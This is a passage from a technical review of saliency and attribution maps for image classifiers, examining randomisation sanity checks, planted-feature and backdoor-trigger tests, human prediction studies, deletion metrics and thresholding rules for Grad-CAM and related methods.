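where μ is a mean, σ² a variance, σ_AB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both maps are zero throughout a window, the score is 1, which means perfect agreement. After its ReLU, a Grad-CAM map can have large areas like this, and they raise the average even if the bright parts have moved.

### Does the task decide the result?

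Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a trained and a random network can have similar maps because of the images used, even if the saliency method is sensitive to the network's weights. For example, an MNIST image contains only a digit. The trained network uses the digit to classify the image, and a random network may respond to it because nothing else is there. ImageNet photographs often have one centred object, which could have the same effect.

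They therefore propose averaging the difference between the maps over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ P(t | x) × [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)].

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the map for image x from a network trained on task t, S(x; M′) is the map from a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The original test covers only the ordinary classification task.

For one new task, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell these images from complete ones. They also added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digits, then trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit. Each reached 99% accuracy. Finally, they put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy on these pairs.

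In all three cases, the guided map looked clearly different for the trained network than for a random one. When two objects were in view, the trained network's guided map highlighted the relevant one, as did its plain gradient. The evidence is example images rather than similarity scores, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. The result is also consistent with the recovery argument, because the guided map uses only active cells and training can change which cells respond to an irrelevant object.

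The reply doesn't show that the method works for ordinary photographs. A doctor who sees the guided map of a bone X-ray can't tell from it whether the network has learned anything, since random weights give the same picture. The doctor has this problem whether the fault lies with the method alone or with the combination of method and task.

### Noise, order and normalisation

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that noisy maps have an advantage in this test. If two maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero, which makes the second factor of SSIM small, and the method is scored as highly sensitive to the model. In Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration, which compared saliency maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, the average similarity was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures. A method that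 returned fresh noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect score.

This weakens the evidence for the plain gradient, whose maps are noisy for reasons that have little to do with the test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reduced the noise by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image. The saliency maps from before and after randomisation then became much more similar, while guided maps barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains only a small part of the differences.

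Randomising the layers from the top down initially leaves the lower layers intact, which limits how much a faithful map can change. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake affect the output. Binder and colleagues also show that strong activations usually continue to dominate under random weights. For example, if the weights are normally distributed and one activation is ten times another and has a positive weight, the weaker activation contributes at least as much in only about 3% of cases.

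Some networks also have connections that skip the randomised layer. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the top of a ResNet-34, and the new class scores still correlated strongly with the old ones. Since the network had barely changed, a completely different map would have been wrong.

This objection applies to the early steps of the cascade, where much of the trained network remains. It is much weaker for the last step, where every weight is random but the guided map still looks the same. Hedström and colleagues recommend randomising from the bottom up or comparing only the original network with a fully random one.

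**Signs and scale.** Dropping the signs can turn a pass into a failure, as with input × gradient. Rescaling each map by its minimum and maximum is also a problem because a single extreme pixel can set the scale of the whole map. Binder and colleagues instead divide by a measure of the map's average squared value. The result also depends on the type of correlation used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies the original test to a new transformer, reports that rank correlation fell more steeply than ordinary correlation when the final classification layer was randomised.

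Hedström and colleagues also proposed a version that compares the entropy of the maps instead of comparing them pixel by pixel. They sort each map's values into a histogram and compute its entropy, ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of values in bin i. Entropy is higher when the values are spread more evenly over the bins. The score is the relative increase in entropy after full randomisation, (ξ_random − ξ_trained)/ξ_trained, on the assumption that a random network should give a less informative map.

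Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient on this score, the reverse of the original conclusion. Grad-CAM sometimes ranked slightly below a baseline of random values. But the score depends on the entropy of a histogram, which contains no information about location. If randomisation turns the Grad-CAM map [3.5, 0; 0.5, 0] into [0, 0.5; 0, 3.5], every value has moved to another patch, yet the entropy is the same and the score is 0. The new ranking therefore can't show that guided backpropagation reflects the model's reasoning better.

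Hedström and colleagues measured how reliable the three versions were by checking whether each was stable under small disturbances and responded to large ones. All scored between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect. One of the new versions usually did best, but many of the differences were small.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be scored only as pass or fail, while Hedström and colleagues still use graded scores to compare methods. All ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tested, including guided backpropagation, pass under pass-or-fail scoring because every map changed to some degree. This makes the test very easy to pass, and nobody has established how large a change should count.

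### Changing the class

Another way to test a map is to keep the weights and change the class. Rebuffi and colleagues did this with a VGG-16 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. For each photograph, they computed one map for the highest-scoring class and another for the lowest-scoring class, then calculated the rank correlation between the two maps.

Guided backpropagation produced almost the same maps for the most and least likely classes, with correlations close to 1 at every layer tested. This is expected from the recovery argument, because choosing another class changes which active filters enter the sum but not their average direction.

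Grad-CAM and gradient × activation gave negative correlations, so places with high values for one class tended to have low values for the other. For one photograph of a corgi, the class with the lowest score was "black widow spider". The network has learned that a corgi's features are evidence against a spider, so a region that raises one score lowers the other.

The small network can reproduce this with a second class whose head weights are the first class's with their signs reversed. The two Grad-CAM maps, [3.5, 0; 0.5, 0] and [0, 1; 0, 2], have a rank correlation of −0.89, while the two saliency maps, which ignore signs, have a correlation of 1.

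A negative correlation therefore shows that the map depends on the class, but not that the second map is useful evidence for that class. In the corgi photograph, the spider map can be brightest where there is least evidence against a spider, such as the background. Rescaling then makes that area as bright as the dog in the corgi map, and a viewer could conclude that the network detected a spider there.

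Rebuffi and colleagues consider zero the ideal correlation, because the least likely class is usually absent from the image and its map should contain no information. But random noise would also give a correlation of zero, so this measure can't distinguish an informative method from a useless one. A negative correlation isn't necessarily a fault either, if the network does treat the same features as evidence for one class and against the other.

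They also tried to make maps more specific by updating the weights with one small training step towards the chosen class before computing the map. This moved correlations closer to zero for nearly all methods, but the map then explains a slightly different network from the one that classified the photograph.

Class insensitivity also affects layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) when it ignores all negative contributions. Sixt and colleagues found almost no difference between its maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16. At each layer, this version of LRP multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries, and repeated multiplication makes different starting signals alike. For example, the matrix [2, 1; 1, 2] turns the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (14, 13) and (13, 14) after three layers. Guided backpropagation's filters can still have negative weights, so it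 fails for a different reason.

### Why passing is not enough

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes passing the randomisation test as a necessary condition that even a naive method should meet. If replacing the weights changes what the network computes, a map that stays the same can't be faithful to both networks. The condition applies across many images and tasks, since two different networks may rely on the same region of one photograph. It also applies only if randomising the weights changes the network's behaviour, and Binder and colleagues' ResNet example shows that it may not.

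These tests check only whether the map changes when the weights or the class change, not whether the changes are correct. A program could seed a random number generator with the weights and the chosen class and print the output as a heatmap. The map would change completely with each new set of weights or class, but it would contain no information about which pixels matter.

Grad-CAM is a less artificial example. Its maps depend on both the weights and the class, yet in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' masked VGG-16 it highlighted animals in a part of the image that could not affect the score. Randomising the weights can't reveal this error, because the map changes with the channel weights while still highlighting areas the network doesn't use. Finding the error required a network in which the researchers knew which pixels could affect the score.

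## Do the maps reveal what a classifier relies on, and do they help people?

Researchers test whether maps mark the right pixels in photographs by planting a feature they know the classifier uses and checking whether the maps highlight it.

### A feature the classifier has to use

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained ResNet-34 networks to separate pairs of similar bird species. Before training, they replaced the species labels with random ones, so nothing in the original photographs could predict the label. They then altered only the photographs with one of the two labels. The alteration was a watermark, a stripe of random pixels, a stripe of shifted colours, a dimmed centre or blurred edges.

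A network that ignores the alteration would be right only about half the time on new photographs. Of the 100 networks, 70% reached an accuracy above 95%, so they must have used it. Zhou and colleagues scored each map for these networks by the share of its total that fell in the altered region F:

Attr%(F) = (Σ |sᵢ| over the pixels in F) / (Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels),

where sᵢ is the map's value at pixel i. They expected scores near 100%. A map of random values would score about the same as F's share of the image. They used the same region for the unaltered photographs, because a network can also recognise a class by the absence of a watermark.

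They tested saliency maps, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. LIME hides segments of the image and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, while SHAP estimates Shapley values. None of the five consistently scored near 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the altered region covered 40% of the image. Because ResNet-34 uses global average pooling, Grad-CAM loses no information by averaging the gradients, so its failures must have another cause.

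The maps also did not reliably reflect how much the networks relied on the alteration. This reliance had to grow as accuracy rose during training, but only SHAP's scores for the watermark rose consistently, while the trend was weak or noisy for other combinations of method and alteration. Making the alteration more visible had no consistent effect on the scores, except for SHAP with the watermark. Maps often marked a watermark better than the place where one was missing, so they could mislead people about why a network rejected a class.

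In another experiment, each photograph kept its original label with probability r, so the species also helped to predict the label. For a perfect classifier, the Shapley value of the altered region is then at least 1.5 − r of the total, so the region should receive at least 70% when r = 0.8. The saliency map's scores followed this range for the watermark, but only on photographs that contained it.

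A person might still notice the feature on a map with a low score. If the altered region covers 5% of the image and its average gradient is ten times that of the rest, the region gets only about 34% of the total, although it stands out clearly. Grad-CAM is limited instead by its low resolution. For an image 224 pixels wide, the last layer of ResNet-34 has a 7×7 grid with cells 32 pixels apart, so the map can't stay inside a narrow stripe.

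The test also guarantees only that the network's accuracy comes from the altered region. Pixels elsewhere can still affect the class score without changing many predictions, and a saliency map correctly shows that sensitivity. The test scores are therefore a better guide to whether a map reveals a shortcut than to whether the gradient is accurate.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before examining a real classifier, developers train one that has to use a known feature and check that their method finds it. This seems sensible because success depended so much on the type of alteration, and a method that finds watermarks may still miss a change in colour.

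### Backdoors

A classifier with a backdoor predicts a chosen class whenever an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. *What Do You See?* (2020) uses the trigger's known position to judge attribution maps. Adding the trigger changes the prediction, so a map for the new class should highlight the trigger.

Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, added trigger patches to 100 images that didn't show the backdoor's target class. They compared 16 attribution methods with an edge detector, scoring each map by its average absolute difference from a mask with 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere.

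Only occlusion, which covers the image one patch at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Saliency maps, LIME and three other methods were only modestly better than the edge detector on average. Casper also compared the methods with a blank map of zeros, and again only occlusion consistently did better.

A blank map is a hard baseline to beat when the trigger is small. If the trigger covers 5% of the image, the blank map has an error of 0.05. A map with 1 on the trigger and 0.1 everywhere else has an error of 0.095, even though it ranks every trigger pixel above every other pixel. The edge detector is an easier baseline because its bright lines all over the image count as errors, so a saliency map that beats it only modestly has done poorly.

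Occlusion may have done well partly because a patch can easily cover the compact triggers used in the test. Casper and colleagues point out that occlusion is known to work poorly on small features, large features and sets of features.

*MISA* (2021) gives an example of Grad-CAM failing on a backdoored image. Februus, a defence against backdoors, treats the area where the Grad-CAM map exceeds 0.8 as the trigger. In the example, this area contained ordinary image features and missed the main part of the trigger. One example can't show how often this error happens, but the paper also reports that coarse maps such as Grad-CAM significantly lower the true positive rate, the share of backdoored images that a defence catches. Both results come from a paper that proposes a competing defence.

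### Doctors and nurses

In a more encouraging example, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that it had learned to use gender. It had misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors.

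In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues added images of female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same. After retraining, test accuracy rose to 90%, and in the examples shown, the maps highlighted white coats and stethoscopes instead of faces.

A rule based on gender alone would classify 85.5% of the search-engine images correctly, the average of 78% and 93%. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in both jobs, it would get 50% right. If the test set was close to balanced, the original network's 82% accuracy means it also used other features.

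The improvement supports the view that the unbalanced data had harmed the network. But counting men and women in the training images, or among the errors, would have revealed the same problem, so the improvement doesn't show that the maps were needed to find it. A face also shows age and glasses, so a map that highlights the face doesn't identify gender as the cause. Selvaraju and colleagues had to propose gender themselves and then test it by changing the data.

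The case therefore supports using Grad-CAM to suggest hypotheses. It can't show how often such hypotheses are right, because it included no comparison with developers who worked without maps and no count of the times a map suggested a shortcut that didn't exist.

In another example, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for the cat and the dog still highlighted the right animals. The researchers present this as robustness, but neither map explains why VGG-16 predicted an airliner.

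### Can people predict what the classifier will do?

If a map helps people understand a classifier, they should be better at predicting when the classifier will be right. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* with just under 170 graduates in information and communication technology. Each person saw maps from only one method: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME.

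The classifier was a ResNet-50, and the test covered 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, participants saw three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of the class's images the network classified correctly. They then judged which of six further photographs it would get right. The table shows the average results and three of the mathematical metrics that Kares and colleagues computed for the maps.

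| Method | Error in estimated accuracy (points) | Wrong predictions | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Share of map inside the object's box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 | 37% | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 | 39% | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 21.3 | 40% | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.41 |

Grad-CAM gave significantly better accuracy estimates than LIME or guided backpropagation. For the individual photographs, it was significantly better only than LIME. Ratings of trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the groups, so they didn't show which maps were more useful. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that guided backpropagation would do best.

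The differences are small, and how the maps were displayed may explain some of them. The Grad-CAM maps lay over a clearly visible photograph and the LIME maps over a faint one, while the guided maps had no photograph behind them. All groups also saw the original image above the map, which should reduce this effect but may not remove it.

A more serious limitation is that no group worked without maps, so the study can rank the three methods but can't show that any of them helped. Kares and colleagues describe the participants' predictions as only slightly better than chance. The predictions may even have been less accurate than always answering "correct". ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so that answer would have been right about 76% of the time if the 72 test photographs were typical.

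### Metrics and human results

Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics, but Grad-CAM users made the best estimates. Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may suit audits and safety-critical uses, where faithfulness matters most. This advice is hard to defend, because guided backpropagation maps can look almost the same after every weight in the network is randomised.

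Kares and colleagues also checked whether better metric values went with better estimates across the 12 classes. The clearest link was with the share of the map inside the object's box. When this share was 10 percentage points higher, estimates were 1.4 points closer with Grad-CAM and 1.8 points closer with guided backpropagation. This link was not significant for LIME. Better deletion scores went with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, but not for Grad-CAM.

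Other correlations were the opposite of what would be expected. For LIME, better insertion scores went with worse estimates by people. For both Grad-CAM and LIME, people made better estimates when the maps changed more under small changes to the image, although most researchers would consider this sensitivity a fault.

One of the odd results may arise because Kares and colleagues read the sparseness metric backwards. They treat a low value as a sign of a concise map. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (Göller, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) used the same software library but treats a high value as the sign of a focused map. This second reading fits better, because guided backpropagation then has the most concise maps on both sparseness and a separate entropy measure. The result is also no longer odd, because more concise maps then went with better estimates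 for both guided backpropagation and LIME.

These links are weak evidence. There were only 12 classes, which differed in many other ways, and 21 combinations of metric and method. People may also guess a high accuracy when a map covers the object. If the network does well on those classes, their guesses will be close even if they learned nothing from the map.

### What deleting pixels does to an image

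Deletion and insertion tests need no human participants, but they show the network images unlike any it saw in training (the out-of-distribution problem). When a black patch lowers the class probability, the patch may have hidden important evidence, or the network may be reacting to the black shape itself.

In the small network, the most important patch depends on whether we replace patches with black or white. With black, the four patches contribute 9, −2, −1 and −4, so the top-left patch is the most important. With white, where all pixels are 2, the contributions become 1, 0, 3 and −2, so the bottom-left patch is the most important. White strongly activates the second filter, which counts against the class in that patch, so painting the patch white lowers the score by adding evidence against the class rather than by removing support for it. A map that ranks the bottom-left patch first would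 then do better on the test.

Even with a perfect replacement, deletion can miss features that a classifier uses. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an image that contains two features when the classifier needs only one of them, and either will do. Removing just one doesn't change the output, so whichever the test deletes first looks useless.

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, measured the problem on 15 combinations of datasets and convolutional networks. They included an edge detector and a map of random values, which a reliable test should rank below real attribution maps. The table shows average scores for some of the maps, with the last column for a new test they propose.

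| Map | Insertion, blurred start | Insertion, black start | Deletion (lower is better) | Small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.786 | 0.694 | 0.310 | 0.477 |
| Plain gradient | 0.638 | 0.371 | 0.293 | 0.544 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.707 | 0.561 | 0.295 | 0.562 |
| Edge detector | 0.564 | 0.401 | 0.332 | 0.315 |
| Random values | 0.528 | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.281 |

Grad-CAM did much better than the plain gradient on both insertion tests but worse on deletion, where it also did slightly worse than random values. That last gap is tiny compared with the variation between networks, so it doesn't show that Grad-CAM is worse than random values. Deletion barely separated real maps from random values, which came last in only 2 of the 15 combinations on that test, compared with 12 on insertion into a blurred image.

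### Tests with smaller changes

Nieradzik and colleagues change every pixel by one of its 255 brightness steps, in the direction that most increases the network's error. This keeps the images similar to those the network was trained on, unlike blacking out pixels. They then undo the changes in the order given by the map and record how quickly the class probability recovers. A faster recovery gives the map a higher score.

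The new test was much steadier. The probability rose or stayed level in 96.7% of steps, while the deletion and insertion curves moved in the expected direction in only 65% to 67%. Random values came last in all 15 combinations and the edge detector second to last. Rankings also agreed somewhat better across combinations, with an average correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for deletion.

The test used by Nieradzik and colleagues favours gradient maps by design, so their conclusion that SmoothGrad is the best map available goes too far. If every pixel moves by a small amount ε against its gradient gᵢ, the class score falls by about ε × Σ|gᵢ|. Undoing the changes in order of |gᵢ|, largest first, restores the score fastest, and the saliency map ranks pixels in that same order. In the small network, where the total fall is 12ε, the saliency map would get a perfect result even though half of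 its magnitude lies outside the only patch that supports the class.

The real test uses the gradient of the network's error rather than of the class score, so that gradient doesn't exactly match a saliency map. But the test still measures sensitivity to tiny changes. It can't show whether a map identifies the regions that contributed most to the score, which Grad-CAM is meant to find.

ROAR (remove and retrain) removes the highest-ranked pixels from the images in a dataset and trains a new network on the result. Because the new network has seen the blank areas in training, a fall in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels carried useful information, not that the images were unfamiliar. In this test, several attribution methods did little better than random rankings. Zhou and colleagues object that a retrained network can switch to another feature. If the original network used only a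 watermark, but the bird's beak predicts the label equally well, accuracy won't fall when the watermark is removed, and a map that correctly highlighted the watermark will look wrong. A related method, ROAD, avoids retraining and fills the gaps with values closer to those of real images.

### Four ways to remove a patch

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared four ways of deleting image patches on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. Two replaced the patches with "black" or "white" values far outside the range of the scans, and a third used the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, needs no replacement value because it stops the other patches from taking in information from the deleted one.

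The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the transformer's attention weights across layers with gradients for the class.

| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
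| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

When deleted patches were replaced with black ones, confidence fell quickly whichever patches were deleted, so no method did much better than a random order. When attention masking was used instead, a random order scored 0.512 and Grad-CAM 0.336. The choice of replacement can therefore determine whether a study finds any evidence that a map is faithful.

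Poolpol and colleagues' results less clearly support their further conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had the two best scores with every replacement, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. The replacement did greatly change how far both scored above a random order.

Switching from deletion to insertion also changed how the methods compared. With attention masking, the two leading methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, tied on deletion, but Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on insertion, at 0.637 to 0.621. When only the first 30% of the deletion steps counted, Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead. Among the lower-ranked methods, Grad-SAM, which weights attention maps by gradients, was level with HiResCAM on deletion but scored 0.525 to HiResCAM's 0.583 on insertion.

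Much of Grad-CAM's success came from information about the class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all three classes, the deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the score for a random deletion order. They therefore recommend comparing class-specific maps separately from maps that are the same for every class.

Attention masking is the best-supported choice here, but it works only for transformers, and a partial scan may still be out of distribution for a network trained on complete ones. The study also covers only one network, which classified just 57% of the test scans correctly, and it didn't test pixel-level saliency maps.

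### Do more accurate classifiers have more faithful maps?

Göller and colleagues studied how maps change as a classifier improves. They trained three convolutional networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the more recent ConvNeXt-Tiny) on each of ten sets of 80 ImageNet classes, then selected three sets for analysis. For each network and selected set, they took ten versions from different stages of training, giving 90 versions with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. They computed Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer of each version.

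Göller and colleagues measured Grad-CAM's faithfulness by correlating the map's values with the change in the prediction when parts of the image are removed. This measure showed no consistent trend with accuracy for any of the three architectures. The paper's summary says that explanations of ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny became more faithful during training, but this result comes from CRAFT, which explains predictions through learned concepts. They also scored CRAFT with two removal tests that they didn't apply to Grad-CAM, so the difference between the methods may partly reflect the choice of tests.

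The appearance of Grad-CAM maps changed more clearly. As VGG-16 became more accurate, its maps became much more concentrated and more sensitive to slight changes in the image. ResNet-50 showed the same trends, with a weaker increase in concentration, while ConvNeXt-Tiny's maps changed little. Between two versions of VGG-16, a more concentrated map might therefore indicate the more accurate one. This doesn't hold between architectures, because VGG-16's maps were the most concentrated overall and ConvNeXt-Tiny's the least, even at similar accuracies.

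## What does a fixed cutoff do to each kind of map?

A cutoff turns an attribution map into a binary mask by keeping the locations with high values and dropping the rest. Because maps differ in how concentrated they are, the same cutoff can keep a large part of one map but only a few pixels of another.

### Absolute, relative and quantile cutoffs

Let s(x) be a map's value at location x. The common rules are:

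- **Absolute cutoff:** keep x if s(x) ≥ c, where c is a fixed number.
- **Relative cutoff:** keep x if s(x) ≥ τ × max(s), where τ is a fraction such as 0.15 and max(s) is the highest value in the same map.
- **Quantile cutoff:** keep x if s(x) ≥ Q(s), where a fixed share of the map's pixels lies below Q(s). If that share is 95%, the mask keeps the top 5%.

An absolute cutoff c requires the same minimum strength of evidence in every image. It keeps every pixel with a value of at least c, so the mask may cover the whole image or none of it. The right value of c depends on the network and the formula. In the small network, for example, the top-left patch has a value of 3.5 with Grad-CAM and 9 with HiResCAM.

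A relative cutoff keeps pixels whose values are at least a fixed fraction of the map's peak, while a quantile cutoff keeps a fixed share of the pixels. In a 224 × 224 image, the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, whether the photograph shows a distant bird or one that fills the frame.

Relative and quantile cutoffs produce a region even for a class to which the network gives a low score. For example, the small network's reversed class has a score of −2 and a Grad-CAM map of [0, 1; 0, 2], so every relative cutoff keeps the bottom-right patch. An absolute cutoff of 3 would keep the top-left patch for the original class and nothing for the reversed one. If the ReLU sets the whole map to zero, a relative cutoff is also zero and keeps every pixel, so a program has to check for blank maps separately.

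Selvaraju and colleagues used an absolute cutoff in a modified pointing game. They computed a map for each of the network's top five classes, and a method could reject a class if its map's maximum was below a threshold. Rejecting a class that was absent from the photograph counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, compared with 60.30% for c-MWP, a version of excitation backprop that contrasts classes. This suggests that a map's maximum helps show whether the class is present. Dividing the map by its maximum discards that information. However, the score combines correct rejections with correct pointing, so it doesn't show how much the maximum contributed.

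### Spiky and smooth maps

The area a relative cutoff keeps depends on how far the maximum lies above the other values. Suppose the 50,176 values of a saliency map follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones. The maximum is then typically about 11 times the average. A cutoff at 15% of the maximum keeps about 18% of the pixels, and a cutoff at 50% keeps about 0.3%.

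Suppose instead that a Grad-CAM map is one smooth, bell-shaped bump with a standard deviation of 40 pixels. A 15% cutoff keeps 38% of the image and a 50% cutoff keeps 14%. Raising the cutoff therefore shrinks the Grad-CAM mask by a factor of less than 3, compared with more than 50 for the saliency mask. The Grad-CAM mask is also a single disc, while the saliency mask can be scattered across the image.

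Smooth maps can also be sensitive to the cutoff. *CREAM* (2022), which proposes a way to raise the values across the whole object, reports that the usual 20% cutoff on CAM maps seems too high to cover objects completely. But at low cutoffs, a slight change in the cutoff greatly affects how well the mask fits the object.

The small network shows both effects. Its saliency map has two pixels with a value of 2, eight with a value of 1 and six with a value of 0. The table shows how many of its 16 pixels each cutoff keeps, and how many of those are in the top-left patch, the only patch that supports the class.

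| Map | Relative cutoff | Pixels kept | In the top-left patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 40% | 10 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 60% | 2 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM, cells copied | 10% | 8 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM, cells copied | 15% | 4 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM, interpolated | 15% | 8 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM, interpolated | 50% | 4 | 4 |

No relative or quantile cutoff on the saliency map keeps exactly the top-left patch. Two of the patch's pixels have a value of 1, as do six pixels elsewhere, so either type of cutoff keeps all eight or none of them.

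Grad-CAM gives the bottom-left patch 14% of the maximum, so a 15% cutoff removes it and a 10% cutoff keeps it. The 15% cutoff works this way only if upsampling copies each cell's value. Bilinear interpolation spreads the peak into neighbouring patches, and the same cutoff then keeps twice as many pixels. A thresholded map is therefore hard to reproduce unless the paper states both the cutoff and the upsampling method.

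### One extreme pixel

A single pixel can change the whole mask by raising the map's maximum. In the earlier example, adding five times the bottom-right pixel to every class score gave that pixel a gradient of 5 without changing the probabilities. That raises the saliency map's 40% cutoff from 0.8 to 2, so the mask keeps 3 pixels instead of 10. The 60% cutoff keeps only the bottom-right pixel.

A quantile cutoff is much less sensitive to such a pixel, because one new extreme value can push at most one other pixel out of the top 5%. Capping the map at its 99th percentile before applying a relative cutoff also limits the effect. Grad-CAM maps can have an extreme cell too, but on VGG-16 that cell represents a block of 256 pixels, so the mask contains at least a visible patch.

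Very low values matter if the map is rescaled by its minimum as well as its maximum. A cutoff τ on the rescaled map keeps the locations where

s(x) ≥ min(s) + τ × (max(s) − min(s)).

Before the ReLU, the small network's Grad-CAM map is [3.5, −1; 0.5, −2]. A cutoff at 15% of the maximum is 0.525 and keeps only the top-left patch. A cutoff 15% of the way from the minimum to the maximum is −1.175, because the −2 patch lowers it, and keeps every patch except that one.

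Removing the ReLU from Grad-CAM raised the localisation error considerably in Selvaraju and colleagues' test, possibly because they rescaled the maps by their minimum. Without that rescaling, a cutoff at 15% of the maximum would drop negative cells with or without the ReLU, so the masks should differ only slightly, because of interpolation. Rescaling could make the difference large.

### From a mask to a box

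Simonyan and colleagues used two quantile cutoffs to locate objects with saliency maps. They suspected that a map might highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, so a thresholded map would miss the rest. They therefore used pixels above the 95% quantile only as examples of the object's colours, and pixels below the 30% quantile as examples of the background's. GraphCut, a segmentation method, then labelled every pixel as object or background, favouring boundaries where the colour changes. They drew the bounding box around the largest connected region of object pixels.

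Quantile thresholds label some pixels as object and some as background in every photograph, however spiky the map is. But if the object covers only 1% of the image, at least four-fifths of the pixels labelled as object must lie outside it.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, kept CAM values above 20% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. Selvaraju and colleagues did the same for Grad-CAM with a 15% cutoff. Cutoffs still vary in more recent papers. *Region-CAM* (2025) uses 35% and describes this procedure as common practice. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) got a good box at 45% on one radar image, where 30% included too much background, but other images in the study needed different cutoffs.

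Even the definition of a connected region can change the box. At a 60% cutoff, the two pixels kept from the small network's saliency map touch only at a corner. If diagonal neighbours count as connected, the box around them is exactly the top-left patch. Otherwise, the largest region is a single pixel. At 40%, the box covers the whole image if diagonal neighbours count and 3×3 pixels if they don't.

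Taking only the largest region also assumes that the photograph contains one object. If it shows two separate dogs, the box leaves one out, even if the map marks both.

### Localisation errors on VGG-16

Selvaraju and colleagues compared saliency maps and Grad-CAM on the ImageNet localisation task. A guess is correct if it names the right class and the area its box shares with the annotated box is at least half their combined area. Top-5 error allows five guesses per image.

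| Method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | From map to box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 61.12% | 51.46% | Colour segmentation |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 15% of the maximum, largest region |

Much of the error comes from misclassification, since VGG-16's top prediction was wrong for 30.38% of the photographs. Among correctly classified photographs, the box was right for about 62% with Grad-CAM and 56% with the saliency map.

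The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the maps, because the saliency procedure also used the photograph's colours. If colour segmentation filled in missing parts of the object, as Simonyan and colleagues intended, a plain cutoff on the saliency map would probably have done worse. The gap of 4.6 points in top-1 error might then understate Grad-CAM's advantage, but nobody tested both maps with the same procedure here.

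The two rows also seem to come from different experiments. The saliency figures already appear in Zhou, Khosla and colleagues' CAM paper, where the original VGG network had a classification error of 31.2%, not 30.38%. Simonyan and colleagues' own entry in the 2013 ImageNet challenge had a top-5 error of 46.4%, almost the same as Grad-CAM's. This shows that saliency maps don't always give an error of 51.46%, but the entry used a different network and different photographs, so it doesn't show that the two methods are equal.

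Classification errors can hide differences in box accuracy, as in Zhou, Khosla and colleagues' results for AlexNet, an older classifier. Saliency maps had a lower top-1 localisation error than CAM, 65.17% against 67.19%. But the modified network that CAM requires misclassified 51.1% of the photographs, against 42.6% for the original. Among correctly classified photographs, CAM's box was right for about 67% and the saliency map's for about 61%.

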